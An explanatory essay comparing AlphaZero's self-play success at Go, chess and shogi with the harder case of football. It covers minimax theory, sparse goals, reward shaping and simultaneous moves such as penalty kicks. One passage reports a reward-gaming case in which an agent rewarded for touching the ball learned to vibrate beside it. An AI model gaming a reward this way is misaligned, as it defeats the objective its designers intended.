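# Self-Play in Football Compared with Go, Chess and Shogi

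## How self-play mastered board games, and how football differs

Self-play trains a program on games against current or earlier versions of itself. The program starts by making random moves and sees no examples of expert play. In 2017 the London company DeepMind used self-play to build AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can reuse captured pieces as their own) and beat a leading program in each. Those programs could already beat human champions.

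Self-play has done less well at football than at board games. The usual explanations are luck, the rarity of goals, the things a player cannot see, and the need for eleven people to act together. Football does differ from chess in all these ways. Other games can help test whether these differences explain the gap, because they share some of these features with football but not all.

### AlphaZero's training loop

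AlphaZero combines a neural network (in effect a very large formula with adjustable parameters) with a search. The network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability of playing each possible move, along with a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The probabilities are a rough policy, the term researchers use for a rule for choosing actions. The number is a rough estimate of the position's value, which is the result a player can expect from it on average. The network's parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are initially useless.

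In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used Monte Carlo tree search to improve on the network's initial move probabilities. Before each training move, the program tries out 800 imaginary lines of play. At every step of a line, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier lines have not tried much. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the program includes the estimate in the running average for each move that led there. After 800 lines, the program counts how often it tried each available move and turns those counts into probabilities. These are usually better than the initial probabilities because they are based on looking ahead.

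The loop then runs like this:

1. The program plays a whole game against itself, using the search to choose the moves for both sides.
2. The rules of the game settle the result, *z*.
3. For positions from that game, training nudges the network's value estimate *v* towards *z*, and its move probabilities **p** towards the search's probabilities **π**.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

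In symbols, step 3 reduces (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The first term penalises bad predictions of the result, and the second penalises disagreement with the search. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

Most of the cleverness is in the second term. A game of Go can run to hundreds of moves, and the final result is a poor guide to which moves were good, so it helps that the search gives the network something to copy at every move. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, contrast this with simpler reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), which has to work out which of many choices earned the reward. The notes call the search's suggestion "strictly better" each time, which is slightly overstated because a search guided by a bad network can also go wrong, but it helps often enough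 for the network to keep improving.

The search also needs exact rules for which position follows from each move, when the game is over and who has won. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the complete rules, but no other knowledge of the games beyond a few settings, such as the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only program that DeepMind had also trained purely by self-play. McAllester (2020) reports in *AlphaZero Results* that AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100–0 against an earlier AlphaGo that had beaten a human champion. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, and a newer version replaced it only after winning 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero skips this test and always uses its latest version.

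The fullest results are in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
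| Go | 140 million | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% |

The Go figures differ from those in the 2017 preprint, which gave 21 million games and 34 hours for the same number of training steps. Yamashita compared the two versions on a computer Go mailing list and asked whether the change was a typo. That seems unlikely, because the main text of the *Science* paper and DeepMind's announcement both repeat the 13 days. The AlphaGo Zero in the last row is not the strongest version. It had 700,000 training steps, the same as AlphaZero, while DeepMind's longest AlphaGo Zero run had 3.1 million.

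The short training times can be misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games, and in chess these produced well over a thousand games a second. At 380 matches a season, England's Premier League would need about 116,000 years to play 44 million matches.

### What a perfect player would be

Go, chess and shogi are two-player zero-sum games, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games "playing perfectly" has an exact meaning, which matters for the comparison with football.

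Let *u*(*x*, *y*) denote the first player's average result when the first player uses policy *x* and the second uses policy *y*. A cautious first player chooses the policy with the best worst case, which guarantees the maximum over *x* of the minimum over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*). A cautious second player can limit the first to the minimum over *y* of the maximum over *x*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in any finite two-player zero-sum game if the players may randomise. This result is the minimax theorem, and the shared number, *V*, is the value of the game.

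A pair of policies that achieves *V* is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. Equilibria exist in many other games, but in two-player zero-sum games they have two convenient properties. First, a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least *V* on average against any opponent. Second, if a game has several equilibria, the players need not agree on one, because any equilibrium policy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Neither property holds in general when there are more than two players or when the players' interests partly overlap.

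A policy's exploitability measures how far it falls short. It is the amount an opponent gains by playing the best response, which is the policy that does best against that fixed policy. For a first player using *x*, exploitability is *V* minus the minimum over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*). In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1, exploitability is 1 for someone who always plays rock, because an opponent who plays paper wins every time, and 0 for someone who picks each option a third of the time.

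Go, chess and shogi don't require randomising. The players take turns and see the whole board, so every position is a win, a loss or a draw under best play. In principle one could label every position by working backwards from the final ones, but there are too many positions to do this in practice. Most experts believe chess is a draw under best play.

None of this proves that AlphaZero's loop reaches perfect play. Von Neumann's theorem shows only that an optimal strategy exists. A program that always switches to the best response to its latest self can cycle endlessly, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A neural network is also an approximation, and it may be badly wrong about kinds of position that rarely arise in its own games. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that such networks can introduce "spurious approximation errors", but argued that averaging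 over many positions in the search tends to cancel them out. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists settling on inferior strategies among self-play's known limitations. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) leaves a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning to future work.

AlphaZero's results show that it fell short of perfect play. In the preprint's 100-game Go match, it lost 19 of its 50 games as White and 21 of its 50 as Black. There were no draws, and in a game without draws one colour must have a forced win, so a perfect player would have won all 50 games with that colour. AlphaZero was superhuman but still some way from unbeatable. The published matches measured its strength against particular opponents, not its exploitability.

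### Four games called football

In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the method could master "potentially any perfect information game". In such a game, players move in turn and each knows everything that has happened so far, and neither is true of football.

The contrast between chess and football is older than AlphaZero. The organisers of RoboCup, an annual robot football competition that began in 1997, chose football partly because it was so unlike chess. RoboCup's *Objective* describes chess as static, turn-based and played with complete information, and football as dynamic, played in real time and with incomplete information. One program can also control all of a side's chess pieces, while control of a football team is spread among its players.

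But "football" in this research covers four rather different things, and a success in one of them may say little about the others.

The first kind of football is the human game. The second is played by physical robots, usually with fewer players on a smaller pitch, and the robots have to cope with faulty sensors and poor balance. The third is a group of simulations built for robotics research. These include RoboCup's simulation leagues, where software players compete on a virtual pitch, and physics simulators, where a policy controls the joints of a virtual body and must learn to run before it can learn to pass. The fourth is Google Research Football, an open simulator that Google researchers released in 2019. It resembles a commercial football video game.

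Much of the work on eleven-a-side self-play uses Google Research Football. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a full match as 3,000 steps representing 90 minutes, so each step covers 1.8 seconds on the match clock. At every step a player takes one of 19 actions. EnvPool's *Google Research Football* documentation lists them: stay idle, move in one of eight directions, play a short, long or high pass, shoot, slide into a tackle, start sprinting, start dribbling, and three "release" actions that stop a movement, sprint or dribble. The simulator controls the players' bodies, so a player can shoot without having to learn to balance on one leg.

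Some studies add a 20th action that hands the decision to the simulator's built-in player. Song and colleagues found that this greatly speeds up early training, so results with and without it are not directly comparable.

According to DI-engine, a software library that includes the simulator, a policy receives the ball's position in three dimensions, its direction of travel, its rotation, and which team and player have it. It also receives the positions and movements of every player on both sides, including those standing behind a defender. The reward at each step is the change in goal difference, which is zero except when somebody scores. By default the same shot from the same spot can end differently, but researchers can switch this randomness off.

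A learned policy can control one player at a time while built-in code moves the teammates, or learned policies can control the whole team. Many studies report results against the built-in opponent, whose hardest difficulty setting is 1.0.

The table compares what AlphaZero had in its three games with what the human game and Google Research Football offer.

| Go, chess and shogi | Human football | Google Research Football |
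|---|---|---|
| Two players | Two teams of eleven, each player deciding separately | Two teams of eleven, with one policy or several in charge |
| Alternating moves | Everyone acts at once, continuously | Everyone acts at once, at each step |
| Full visibility | Partial views, private plans | Ball and players visible, opponents' current choices hidden |
| No chance | Bounces, slips, weather | Random by default, with an option to switch it off |
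| A result in nearly every game, though chess has many draws | Few goals, frequent draws | No reward until somebody scores |
| Rules that serve as an exact simulator | No exact simulator | The software simulates itself exactly, but not the human game |
| One side's gain is the other's loss | True of a single match | True, since the reward is goal difference |

Some of these rows are not clear-cut. For example, most chess games between strong programs are drawn, and AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of their 1,000 games. AlphaZero still mastered chess, so self-play can succeed without a decisive result in nearly every game.

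The first row depends on how one sets up the game. Manuela Veloso, a co-founder of RoboCup, told Nautilus in 2016 that in chess "it's just one mind. It's not many minds." But in one type of RoboCup league, a single computer on the sideline directs every robot on the team, which makes the team a single player in game theory. In human football, the eleven players on a team make separate decisions based on separate information.

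Football matches the board games only in the last row, and only when a match is taken by itself. In a league that gives three points for a win and one each for a draw, the two teams' combined points are three after a win and two after a draw, so their interests are no longer exactly opposed.

### The argument to be tested

Put together, the case that football is out of reach for AlphaZero's kind of learning goes roughly like this:

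1. Self-play became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi because each has two players, alternating moves, full visibility, no chance, a result in nearly every game and an exact simulator.
2. Football lacks these properties.
3. Without them, either self-play loses its guarantee of leading to strong play, or learning becomes too costly to be practical.
4. So one should not expect self-play to do for football what it did for the board games.

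The board games alone can't support the opening claim, which is about causes. Chess shows that one of the listed properties isn't necessary, since strong programs mostly draw at it and AlphaZero mastered it anyway. All three games share the other five, so three successes aren't enough to tell which of those mattered. Games that differ in one of these properties are much more informative, such as backgammon, which has dice, or poker and Stratego, which hide cards or pieces from the opponent.

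Human football largely lacks these properties, but Google Research Football can have them. Its players can see the whole pitch, researchers can turn off the randomness, and the software is its own exact simulator. If self-play still struggles there with the randomness off, luck can't be the reason.

Neural networks trained by self-play never had the guarantee, even in chess. Chess does have a well-defined target, but most of the properties football lacks are not needed for it. The minimax theorem does not require players to take turns or see everything, and it allows for chance. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has an equilibrium even though its players move simultaneously. Of the properties in premise 1, only "two players" is a condition of the theorem, so the change from players to teams is the most serious threat to the target.

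The argument is probably strongest on the remaining point, the computation needed to find good play. Song and colleagues name five difficulties in the eleven-a-side game: rare rewards, long matches, randomness, working out which player deserves credit for a result, and the enormous number of possible team policies. Nearly all of these concern how hard it is to find good play, and the list doesn't include hidden information. AlphaZero's search in Go chooses among at most 362 moves. A controller choosing for all eleven players in Google Research Football faces 19¹¹ combinations at each step, about 116 trillion, while the opponents are also choosing.

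Football programs also often leave out tree search, which contributed much to AlphaZero's success by suggesting a better move at each step. Song and colleagues train theirs without it, using proximal policy optimisation, a common method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. A weak result from such a program could therefore be due to the game itself, to the missing search, or to football requiring too much computation for search to be included.

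Someone defending the argument also has a reasonable reply to any single counterexample. Self-play might cope with dice in one game and hidden cards in another, yet still fail in a game that combines chance, simultaneous moves, rare rewards and divided control. Testing these properties one at a time can show that none of them alone defeats self-play, but evidence about the combination has to come from games that have most of them at once.

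## Chance and rare goals

When people call football random, they can mean at least three different things, and each causes a different problem for a learning program.

A game has random transitions if the same action in the same situation can lead to different next situations. Dice cause this in backgammon, and a bumpy pitch causes it in football. Outcome noise is the extent to which a single result fails to show which side is stronger. Sparse reward means that nearly every action earns zero reward when a player takes it.

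A game can have chance events, noisy results or sparse rewards without having the other two. Chess has no dice, but two beginners who pick their moves at random will produce very noisy results. A game with thousands of small dice rolls can have almost no noise in its results, because the luck averages out. Go has a very sparse reward, given only as a single number at the end of the game, yet the stronger player usually wins. Football has all three problems, so it's easy to blame one for the effects of another.

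### What dice do to self-play

Backgammon is the obvious test of self-play with random transitions. Two players race their pieces around a track in opposite directions, and a roll of two dice determines which moves are legal. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, more than twenty years before AlphaZero.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated how a game would end from any position. The program played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training adjusted the earlier estimates towards the newer one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. This method, called temporal-difference learning, works because later estimates are usually more accurate, since less of the game is left to predict.

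The network began with random parameters, and its first games sometimes lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Tesauro then used expert knowledge to design inputs that described useful features of a position, and with these the program surpassed every earlier one. The strongest versions therefore had more human help than AlphaZero. MIT's *TD-Gammon* gives the length of training as 1.5 million games.

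In 1991 the first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading backgammon players. A later version lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games is far too few to rank two strong backgammon players, so individual moves are better evidence. Analysts took positions where TD-Gammon and the experts disagreed and had a computer play out each option thousands of times with different dice rolls. In several cases TD-Gammon's move did better, and top players changed their opening moves as a result.

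Tesauro thought the dice had helped for three reasons. They forced the program into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program without dice can keep replaying the same narrow set of games and develop terrible habits that go unpunished. They also helped ensure that even random play eventually finished, so the program always had a result to learn from. Finally, they made the value of a position change gradually. Moving one piece in backgammon usually shifts the chance of winning a little, while in chess it can turn a won position into a lost one, and such abrupt changes are harder for a network to learn.

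Work on Go supports the point about variety. Go has no dice to vary the games, so Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994) had to choose moves partly at random in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. Their simplest network still needed 659,000 training games to narrowly beat a weak public program.

But dice alone aren't enough. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) replaced Tesauro's learning method with a much cruder one. They made small random changes to a network's parameters, played the changed network against the original, and moved the original towards the changed one if it lost. This also produced a decent player, which won about 40% of its games against a moderately good program. Pollack and Blair concluded that much of this success was due to backgammon itself. While the two sides' pieces could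 still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so nearly every move still mattered. Monopoly, they noted, also has dice, but an early lead in it tends to grow. Their explanation is a conjecture, since they didn't train a program on Monopoly.

Dice do make search more expensive. Two dice give 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so a program looking one turn ahead has several hundred continuations to consider, against 30 to 40 in chess. Search can handle this by adding chance nodes, which are points in the tree where luck acts instead of a player. At a player's turn the program looks for the best move. At a chance node it takes an average:

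value of a move = Σ (probability of each roll) × (value of the position after that roll)

In backgammon each double has probability 1/36 and every other roll 1/18.

Stochastic MuZero, which Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, applied this idea to an AlphaZero-style search without giving the program the rules. The program learned to predict each turn in two stages, first the situation right after the player's move and then one of a limited set of chance outcomes, each with a learned probability. The search chose moves much as AlphaZero's did and drew chance outcomes according to their probabilities. The program matched or beat the previous best programs at backgammon and at 2048, a single-player number puzzle, and remained superhuman at Go.

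Random transitions alone therefore don't stop self-play, with or without search. Chance in football is harder to search over because a deflected shot can go in countless directions, far more than the 21 distinct rolls of two dice. A search would have to group these outcomes roughly, and it's hard to know in advance how much that would weaken the play.

### How little one match reveals

Suppose one team averages 1.5 goals a match and its opponent 1.2, and that goals arrive independently, so each team's total follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance that a team with average μ scores exactly *k* goals is then e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!. The combined average of 2.7 is realistic, since *Game Plan* (Tuyls, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2021) gives 2.72 goals a match for the 2019/20 Premier League season.

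Adding up the probabilities of all the scores gives the better team a 44.1% chance of winning, a 25.5% chance of drawing and a 30.4% chance of losing. It draws or loses more than half the time, although it scores 25% more goals than its opponent in the long run.

It takes many matches to detect such an edge. The goal difference in one match has mean 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and the variances of independent counts add, so the variance of the difference is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. Over *n* matches, the average difference has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(2.7/*n*). For the true edge to equal two standard errors, a common rough threshold,

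*n* = 4 × 2.7 / 0.3² = 120 matches.

Even with 120 matches, the observed edge will fall short of the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of clearing it requires about 240 matches. Recording only wins, draws and losses raises the 120 to about 153, because it discards the information in the margin of victory.

If the better team's advantage is only 0.05 goals, the same formula gives 4,320 matches. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of matches required. This matters for self-play because a program's latest version is often only slightly better than the one before.

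Skinner and Freeman (2009), in *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, used the final score to estimate the probability that the losing team was the stronger one. They assumed that any pair of scoring averages was equally likely before the match. Their formula gives 25% after a 1–0 result, 31% after 2–1 and about 6% after 3–0. For World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, the average was 20% without draws and 27% with them. A team in the last 16 must win four knockout matches to take the cup, so the best team's chance of doing so from there is about 0.73⁴, or 28%.

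As Skinner and Freeman acknowledge, the assumption about scoring averages is unrealistic because no team averages hundreds of goals. Real teams' averages are closer together, which makes a misleading result more likely. Skinner and Freeman also checked their model against groups of three teams that had all played one another. If 20% of results are misleading, luck alone should produce a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in about 16% of these groups. The actual figure was 17 out of 147, or 12%. This is within the range expected from the model, though football may be a bit more reliable than the model implies.

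Direct counts of upsets also put football among the less predictable sports, but the counts depend a lot on how researchers identify the weaker team. Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner examined 43,350 matches in England's top division from 1888 to 2005 in *What is the most competitive sport?*. With a draw counted as half a win, the team with the worse record at the time won 45.2% of the time, against 36.4% in American football's NFL. If results were random, the figure would be 50%. But a team's record after a few matches is mostly noise, so the better team probably won some of these "upsets".

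In *Why is soccer so popular*, Vicente, Alleck and colleagues (2024) ranked World Cup teams by their results at earlier tournaments. When they gave past tournaments equal weight, the clearly lower-ranked team won or drew 36% of the time, the second-highest rate among 12 team sports, behind water polo. When they counted only the previous tournament, the figure fell to 22%. Across the 12 sports, those with less frequent scoring had slightly fewer upsets, which gives little support to the idea that rare goals cause upsets, though 12 sports are too few to settle the matter.

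Upsets can also be common because teams are evenly matched. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a model that separates this effect from luck. In most sports and games, they found little evidence of more upsets than the closeness of the competitors would produce.

Comparing football with Go requires the same measure for both games. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) provides one, though it doesn't include football. It rates players from large sets of recorded games and estimates how often a player rated one standard deviation above the opponent would win. The last column applies the two-standard-error calculation to the paper's percentages.

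| Game | Better player's chance of winning | Games needed to show the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 83.3% | About 5 |
| Backgammon | 53.6% | About 770 |

In the Poisson example, the better football team wins 56.9% of the time if a draw counts as half a win. This is much closer to the figure for backgammon than to the one for Go, although the football figure depends on the goal averages chosen and the backgammon figure depends partly on who played on one gaming website. Self-play mastered backgammon even though a better player's advantage can take hundreds of games to show, so the randomness of football results is a weak reason to think self-play can't master football.

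Noise can still damage training if the method relies on single results. In their first experiments, Pollack and Blair replaced the current network, the champion, whenever a changed version, the challenger, won more than half of a few games. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity", because lucky challengers kept replacing better champions. Playing each pair of games with the same dice and the sides reversed helped by cancelling some of the luck. It also helped to move the champion's parameters only 5% of the way towards a winning challenger's, so that one lucky win could do little harm.

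Modern methods also make small adjustments based on many games. They don't need to test whether each new version is better than the last, and AlphaZero dropped that test. A lucky win pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but over enough matches these pushes tend to cancel out.

### When nobody scores

Go gives a reward only at the end of the game, but nearly every game has a winner. The second player usually receives compensation that includes half a point, such as 6½ points, and *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill* notes that this makes a draw impossible. With this compensation, even two networks that play at random produce a winner and a loser in every game, so they have results to learn from at the start of training.

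Unskilled football sides will mostly draw 0–0. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), who introduced the simulator in *Google Research Football*, point out that a first goal may need a long run of successful actions, from getting past the defence to beating the goalkeeper. For example, if two untrained sides average 0.05 goals each per match, the Poisson model gives a goalless draw in e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of their matches.

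A program learns almost nothing from a goalless draw. If nearly every match ends 0–0, a network that always predicts a value of 0 is nearly always right, so training barely changes its estimates. Those estimates also rate every action the same, so the program can predict the results of its own matches almost perfectly and still play badly.

Once a goal does arrive, the program has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. Tuyls and colleagues describe the valuing of football actions as an example of this problem, which researchers call temporal credit assignment. A match in Google Research Football lasts 3,000 steps, compared with 50 or 60 moves in backgammon. (How to divide the credit among teammates is a separate problem, and belongs with cooperation.)

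Most learning methods use a discount factor, γ, to make distant rewards count for less. The program tries to maximise

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.999, a goal 3,000 steps away has a weight of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. At kick-off, a goal at the final whistle is therefore worth a twentieth of an immediate one. With γ = 0.993, which Kurach and colleagues selected for one of their methods after trying several values, the weight is less than one in a billion.

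A lower discount factor (γ) reduces noise, because an action no longer gets credit or blame for everything that happens in the rest of the match, but it also changes the program's objective. Even with γ = 0.999, a goal 1,000 steps away (30 minutes on the match clock) has a weight of only 0.37. Scoring now and conceding two goals half an hour later would count as 1 − 2 × 0.37 = +0.26, although the side is a goal worse off. Setting γ to 1 removes this distortion but restores all the noise.

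### Extra rewards and easier starts

Another way to deal with rare goals is reward shaping, or rewarding the program for progress towards a goal as well as for scoring. Google Research Football's built-in version divides the opponent's half into ten zones by distance from goal and gives a side 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each. A side that scores without visiting every zone still receives the remaining rewards, so the bonus doesn't discourage long shots.

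Kurach and colleagues compared training with and without this bonus, using three standard learning methods. The comparison shows how much the reward matters, but it isn't evidence about self-play because the programs played against the simulator's built-in opponent. The figures are average goal differences per match.

| Method and training steps | Easy opponent, goals only | Easy, with bonus | Hard opponent, goals only | Hard, with bonus |
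|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 | 8.71 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 | 12.83 | −0.47 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 8.16 | 7.06 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

The bonus greatly helped PPO against the easy opponent and IMPALA against the hard one. Ape-X DQN gained much less, and did slightly worse with the bonus against the easy opponent. It also used the highest discount factor, 0.999, which might have helped it learn from distant goals, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. Without the bonus, its result of 0.27 against the hard opponent is within the variation between training runs, so rewarding only goals did not produce a clear win there.

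With shaping, a program may learn to collect the bonus instead of trying to win. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a football example in 1999. Two researchers had rewarded a player for touching the ball, because possession matters. The player learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, for a single learner, one kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. Each situation *s* has a score Φ(*s*), such as how far forward the ball is, and the learner receives a bonus of γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) at every step. With γ = 1, moving the ball forward gives a positive bonus and letting it come back gives an equal negative one, so going back and forth earns nothing.

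The zone bonus in Google Research Football doesn't have this form, because a side keeps the reward after losing the ball. Giving the bonus only once per zone limits the problem, but the full bonus still equals the reward for a goal. A side that visits all ten zones and loses 0–1 gets the same total reward as one that stays in its own half and draws 0–0. In self-play, if both sides can earn the bonus, a goalless draw can give each of them +1. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the convenient properties of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games no longer apply. Subtracting the opponent's bonus from one's own would make the game zero-sum again, but it wouldn't stop either side from valuing territory too highly.

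A curriculum starts training on easier tasks without changing the reward. The simulator has 11 practice scenarios, from a lone player in front of an empty goal to a corner kick against a full team. Kurach and colleagues found that PPO and IMPALA could solve the empty-goal scenarios within a million steps, while most of the others took between 5 and 50 million. TiZero, a program for the full eleven-a-side game, relies on both a curriculum and extra rewards.

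Starting games from positions a few actions away from scoring can make it much easier for a program to learn to score. Suppose that scoring takes five correct actions in a row and that each step offers 19 choices. A program choosing at random would succeed about once in 19⁵ attempts, or 2.5 million. If it starts one action away from scoring, it needs about 19 attempts to find the last action. It can then start two actions away and learn the one before, and so on, for a total of roughly 95 attempts. The example exaggerates the difference because real football has many routes to goal.

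Most earlier work on such starts involved a single learner. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to self-play between two opponents. The method begins some training games from positions in recorded games. The recorded players need basic competence but not good strategy, because training uses the positions they reached and ignores their choices.

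The test used two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, with a walking task added. To play a card, a player had to walk across a grid to the right square in 10 or 20 steps, with no step to spare, or forfeit the game. This is a bit like football, where a side has to control the ball for some time before it can carry out a plan. The original card games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Goofspiel with 20-step walks, ordinary self-play learned essentially nothing, while self-play from recorded positions kept improving.

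Starting training games from recorded positions can cause problems when players can't see everything. Suppose one player makes a secret choice and the other has to guess it. If training games start just after the choice, with both options equally common, the guesser learns to expect a fifty-fifty split even when a real opponent would strongly prefer one option. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to expose this problem, training only from recorded positions left the policy highly exploitable. They largely fixed it by starting half the games normally and telling the network which kind of start each game had. The problem shouldn't arise in Go, where the best move in a position generally doesn't depend on how the players got there. It is probably small in Google Research Football, since players can see the whole pitch. Lanier and colleagues tested the method only on small games, so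 it is not yet known how well it scales.

### Buying more matches

One could object that none of this matters much in simulation, because a computer can play 120,000 matches if 120 aren't enough. Noise would then add only a fairly small amount of computation.

The objection is largely right about outcome noise. Kurach and colleagues report that a single six-core machine can run about 140 million steps of Google Research Football a day, or roughly 47,000 full matches. At that speed, the 120 matches in the Poisson example take about four minutes, and the 4,320 needed for an edge of 0.05 goals take a little over two hours. These figures exclude the time the players' networks need to choose their actions, which can be much longer. But the matches can be split across more machines, and averaging over enough matches makes the effect of luck negligible.

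The extra matches needed to average out noise take little computing time for a program without search, but far more for one that searches before each move. If a football program tried 800 lines of play before each move, as AlphaZero did in training, and each line needed just one new simulator step, a 3,000-step match would take 2.4 million steps. The same machine would then get through about 58 matches a day, and 4,320 matches would take more than ten weeks.

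Extra matches help less with rare goals. If the untrained sides score at all, extra matches will eventually produce some lucky goals to learn from. But they won't correct a badly designed bonus or a discount factor that undervalues the last half-hour, because the program will just learn the wrong aim more precisely.

Outside simulation, the objection fails even for noise, because real teams play each other too rarely to average it out. Two Premier League teams play each other twice a season in the league, so 120 matches between them would take 60 years, longer than any player's career.

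## Hidden information and simultaneous moves

Unlike chess players, football players have to act without knowing things that other players know or are choosing at that moment. Game theorists call this imperfect information. A defender facing a winger doesn't know which way the winger will go, because the winger is still deciding. The defender also doesn't know what the other team has rehearsed for its next corner, and can't see the striker running behind the defender's back.

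Google Research Football has much less hidden information than this, because a policy can observe the whole pitch. A human defender has to work out where a striker is and predict what the striker will do next, while the policy only has to make the prediction.

Simultaneous moves cause the same problem as hidden cards. Two simultaneous choices can be described as one choice followed by another, as long as the second player doesn't find out what the first player chose. Methods invented for poker can then handle both.

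### Why a situation has no value of its own

AlphaZero's search can evaluate a chess move by the position it leads to, because that position's value under best play depends only on what can happen afterwards.

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, one player has secretly chosen and the other is about to choose. If the first player always picks rock, the second can play paper and expect +1. If the first player picks each option a third of the time, the second expects 0 whatever they play. The second player sees the same thing in both cases, but the value of the situation differs because it depends on the first player's policy, including how likely the first player was to pick the options they didn't pick this time.

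*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) states that the value of a decision depends on what the players do afterwards, what they did before, and what they would have done in circumstances that never arose. Feints in football are an example. When a midfielder shapes to shoot, whether a defender should throw themselves in front of the ball depends on how often that midfielder fakes the shot and passes instead. The defender can't learn this by studying the current situation more closely.

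### The penalty kick

Penalties are the simplest real example of simultaneous moves in football. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, less time than a goalkeeper needs to see the shot and get to it, so the kicker and goalkeeper have to choose a side at roughly the same moment. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) covers 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England.

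A kicker's natural side is the side that is easier to hit with the inside of the foot. For a right-footed player, this is the keeper's right. Palacios-Huerta counted the few shots down the middle as natural because professionals said they found them as easy as shots to their natural side. The table gives the percentage of penalties scored for each combination of choices.

| | Keeper dives to the non-natural side | Keeper dives to the natural side |
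|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the non-natural side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If both always pick the natural side, the kicker should switch, and then the keeper should follow. The Nash equilibrium is therefore a mixture, which one can find by solving for the probabilities that give each player no reason to prefer either side.

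Let *q* be the probability that the keeper dives to the non-natural side. The kicker's scoring rates are then

non-natural shot: 58.30*q* + 94.97(1 − *q*) = 94.97 − 36.67*q*

natural shot: 92.91*q* + 69.92(1 − *q*) = 69.92 + 22.99*q*

If one of these were higher, the kicker would always choose that side, and the keeper would do better by diving there more often. At the equilibrium they must be equal, so 25.05 = 59.66*q* and *q* = 42.0%.

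The kicker's optimal mixture gives the same scoring rate whichever way the keeper dives. Let *p* be the probability of a non-natural shot. The kicker scores 92.91 − 34.61*p* percent of the time if the keeper dives to the non-natural side and 69.92 + 25.05*p* percent if the keeper dives to the natural side. These rates are equal when 22.99 = 59.66*p*, or *p* = 38.5%. Substituting this *p* into either formula gives a scoring rate of 79.6%, which is the value of the game.

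A chess-style search that treats the penalty as two moves, the kick and then the dive, would get it wrong. It would assume that the keeper answers each shot by diving the same way, which gives a scoring rate of 58.30% for shots to the non-natural side and 69.92% for shots to the natural side. It would therefore recommend always shooting to the natural side and predict a scoring rate of 69.92%. But the keeper can't see the shot before diving, so a kicker who mixes the two sides in the right proportions scores almost ten percentage points more. The predicted rate would be correct only if the kicker always shot to the natural side, because keepers would then learn to dive that way.

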